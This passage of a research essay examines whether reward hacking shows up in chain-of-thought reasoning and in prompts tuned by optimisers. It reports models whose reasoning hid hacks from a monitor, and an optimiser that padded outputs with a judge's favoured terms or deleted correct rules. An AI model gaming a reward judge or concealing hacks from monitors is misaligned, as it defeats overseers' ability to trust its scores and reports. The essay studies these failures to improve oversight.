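A model can follow a hint or leave out self-criticism without planning it in writing, but Biddulph and Carroll expect a complicated exploit, such as one in a programming task, to show up in a model's reasoning as clearly as in a prompt. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give some reason to doubt that the reasoning will reveal it. They trained three models with rewards that contradicted the task, and a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the reward-hacking answers. On a task that rewarded code for passing some tests but failing others, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases like "Output code". On another task, models wrote up to three times the word limit while reasoning about how to stay within it.

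Yan and Hewitt's remedy resembles prompt optimisation. A language model reads high- and low-scoring attempts and writes eight guesses about what earns a high reward. The method keeps the guess that, when added to an untrained model's prompt, most improves that model's score. It then repeats the training with this guess in the prompt for half the attempts, but updates the model as if the guess had not been there. The monitor then flagged 85% of hacking answers. It also raised more false alarms, including some about models trained on the correct reward.

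Most of the GEPA runs have a different weakness as evidence, because three of the four versions told the reflecting model to look for hacks. This makes it less surprising that the model wrote them down. Only two runs without that instruction reached a hacking rate above 60%, one on flattery and one on word chains. In the word-chain run, the monitor's recall was 0.32, well below the 0.93 for the other versions but still above its recall for reasoning. With hints, the instruction made almost no difference to recall.

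An optimised prompt may also fail to mention a hack that the model already uses. In an early version of the word-chain task, Qwen rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so the optimiser didn't need to add an instruction against self-criticism. These results all come from a single model doing the tasks.

### Prompts tuned to a rubric judge

With a rubric judge, a reward hack may be hard to recognise even when it is written out in the prompt. Policies trained on rubric scores learned to pad their answers with facts and safety disclaimers. An optimised prompt might produce the same padding with an instruction to be thorough and mention every relevant risk, which looks like good advice.

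*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case like this from a system that reviews contracts. An LLM judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser added an instruction to begin each explanation with set phrases full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding faults in contracts. Only the separate measure of precision revealed this, since an instruction to use standard terminology is hardly suspicious. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the more general point that a person can inspect a small change to a prompt and still find its effects hard to predict.

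Someone who reads only the final prompt can also miss what the optimiser removed. In another of Wahi's cases, a software bug had marked some faulty contracts as acceptable. The optimiser deleted correct rules about tax clauses from the prompt because following them counted as an error. A reviewer would have noticed only by comparing the new prompt with the old one. Wahi's reports are observations from a working system with small test sets, not controlled experiments.

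It therefore makes sense for developers to read each change to a prompt, remove suspicious instructions to test their effect, and measure the results with something other than the judge that guided the search. Biddulph and Carroll's monitor had a description of each hack, so its recall doesn't show how often a reader would notice an unfamiliar one.

They also didn't give GEPA a judge's justifications, which could make reward hacking easier or harder for a reader to spot in the prompt. A justification that praises a disclaimer might lead the reflecting model to write that disclaimers earn points. But judges often leave out what influenced their scores. If a judge scores long answers higher but cites their accuracy, the prompt might ask for accuracy while its examples and format lead to long answers. An experiment could test this by running GEPA on the same flawed rubric with and without the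 justifications, then asking people who don't know the flaw to find it in the prompts.
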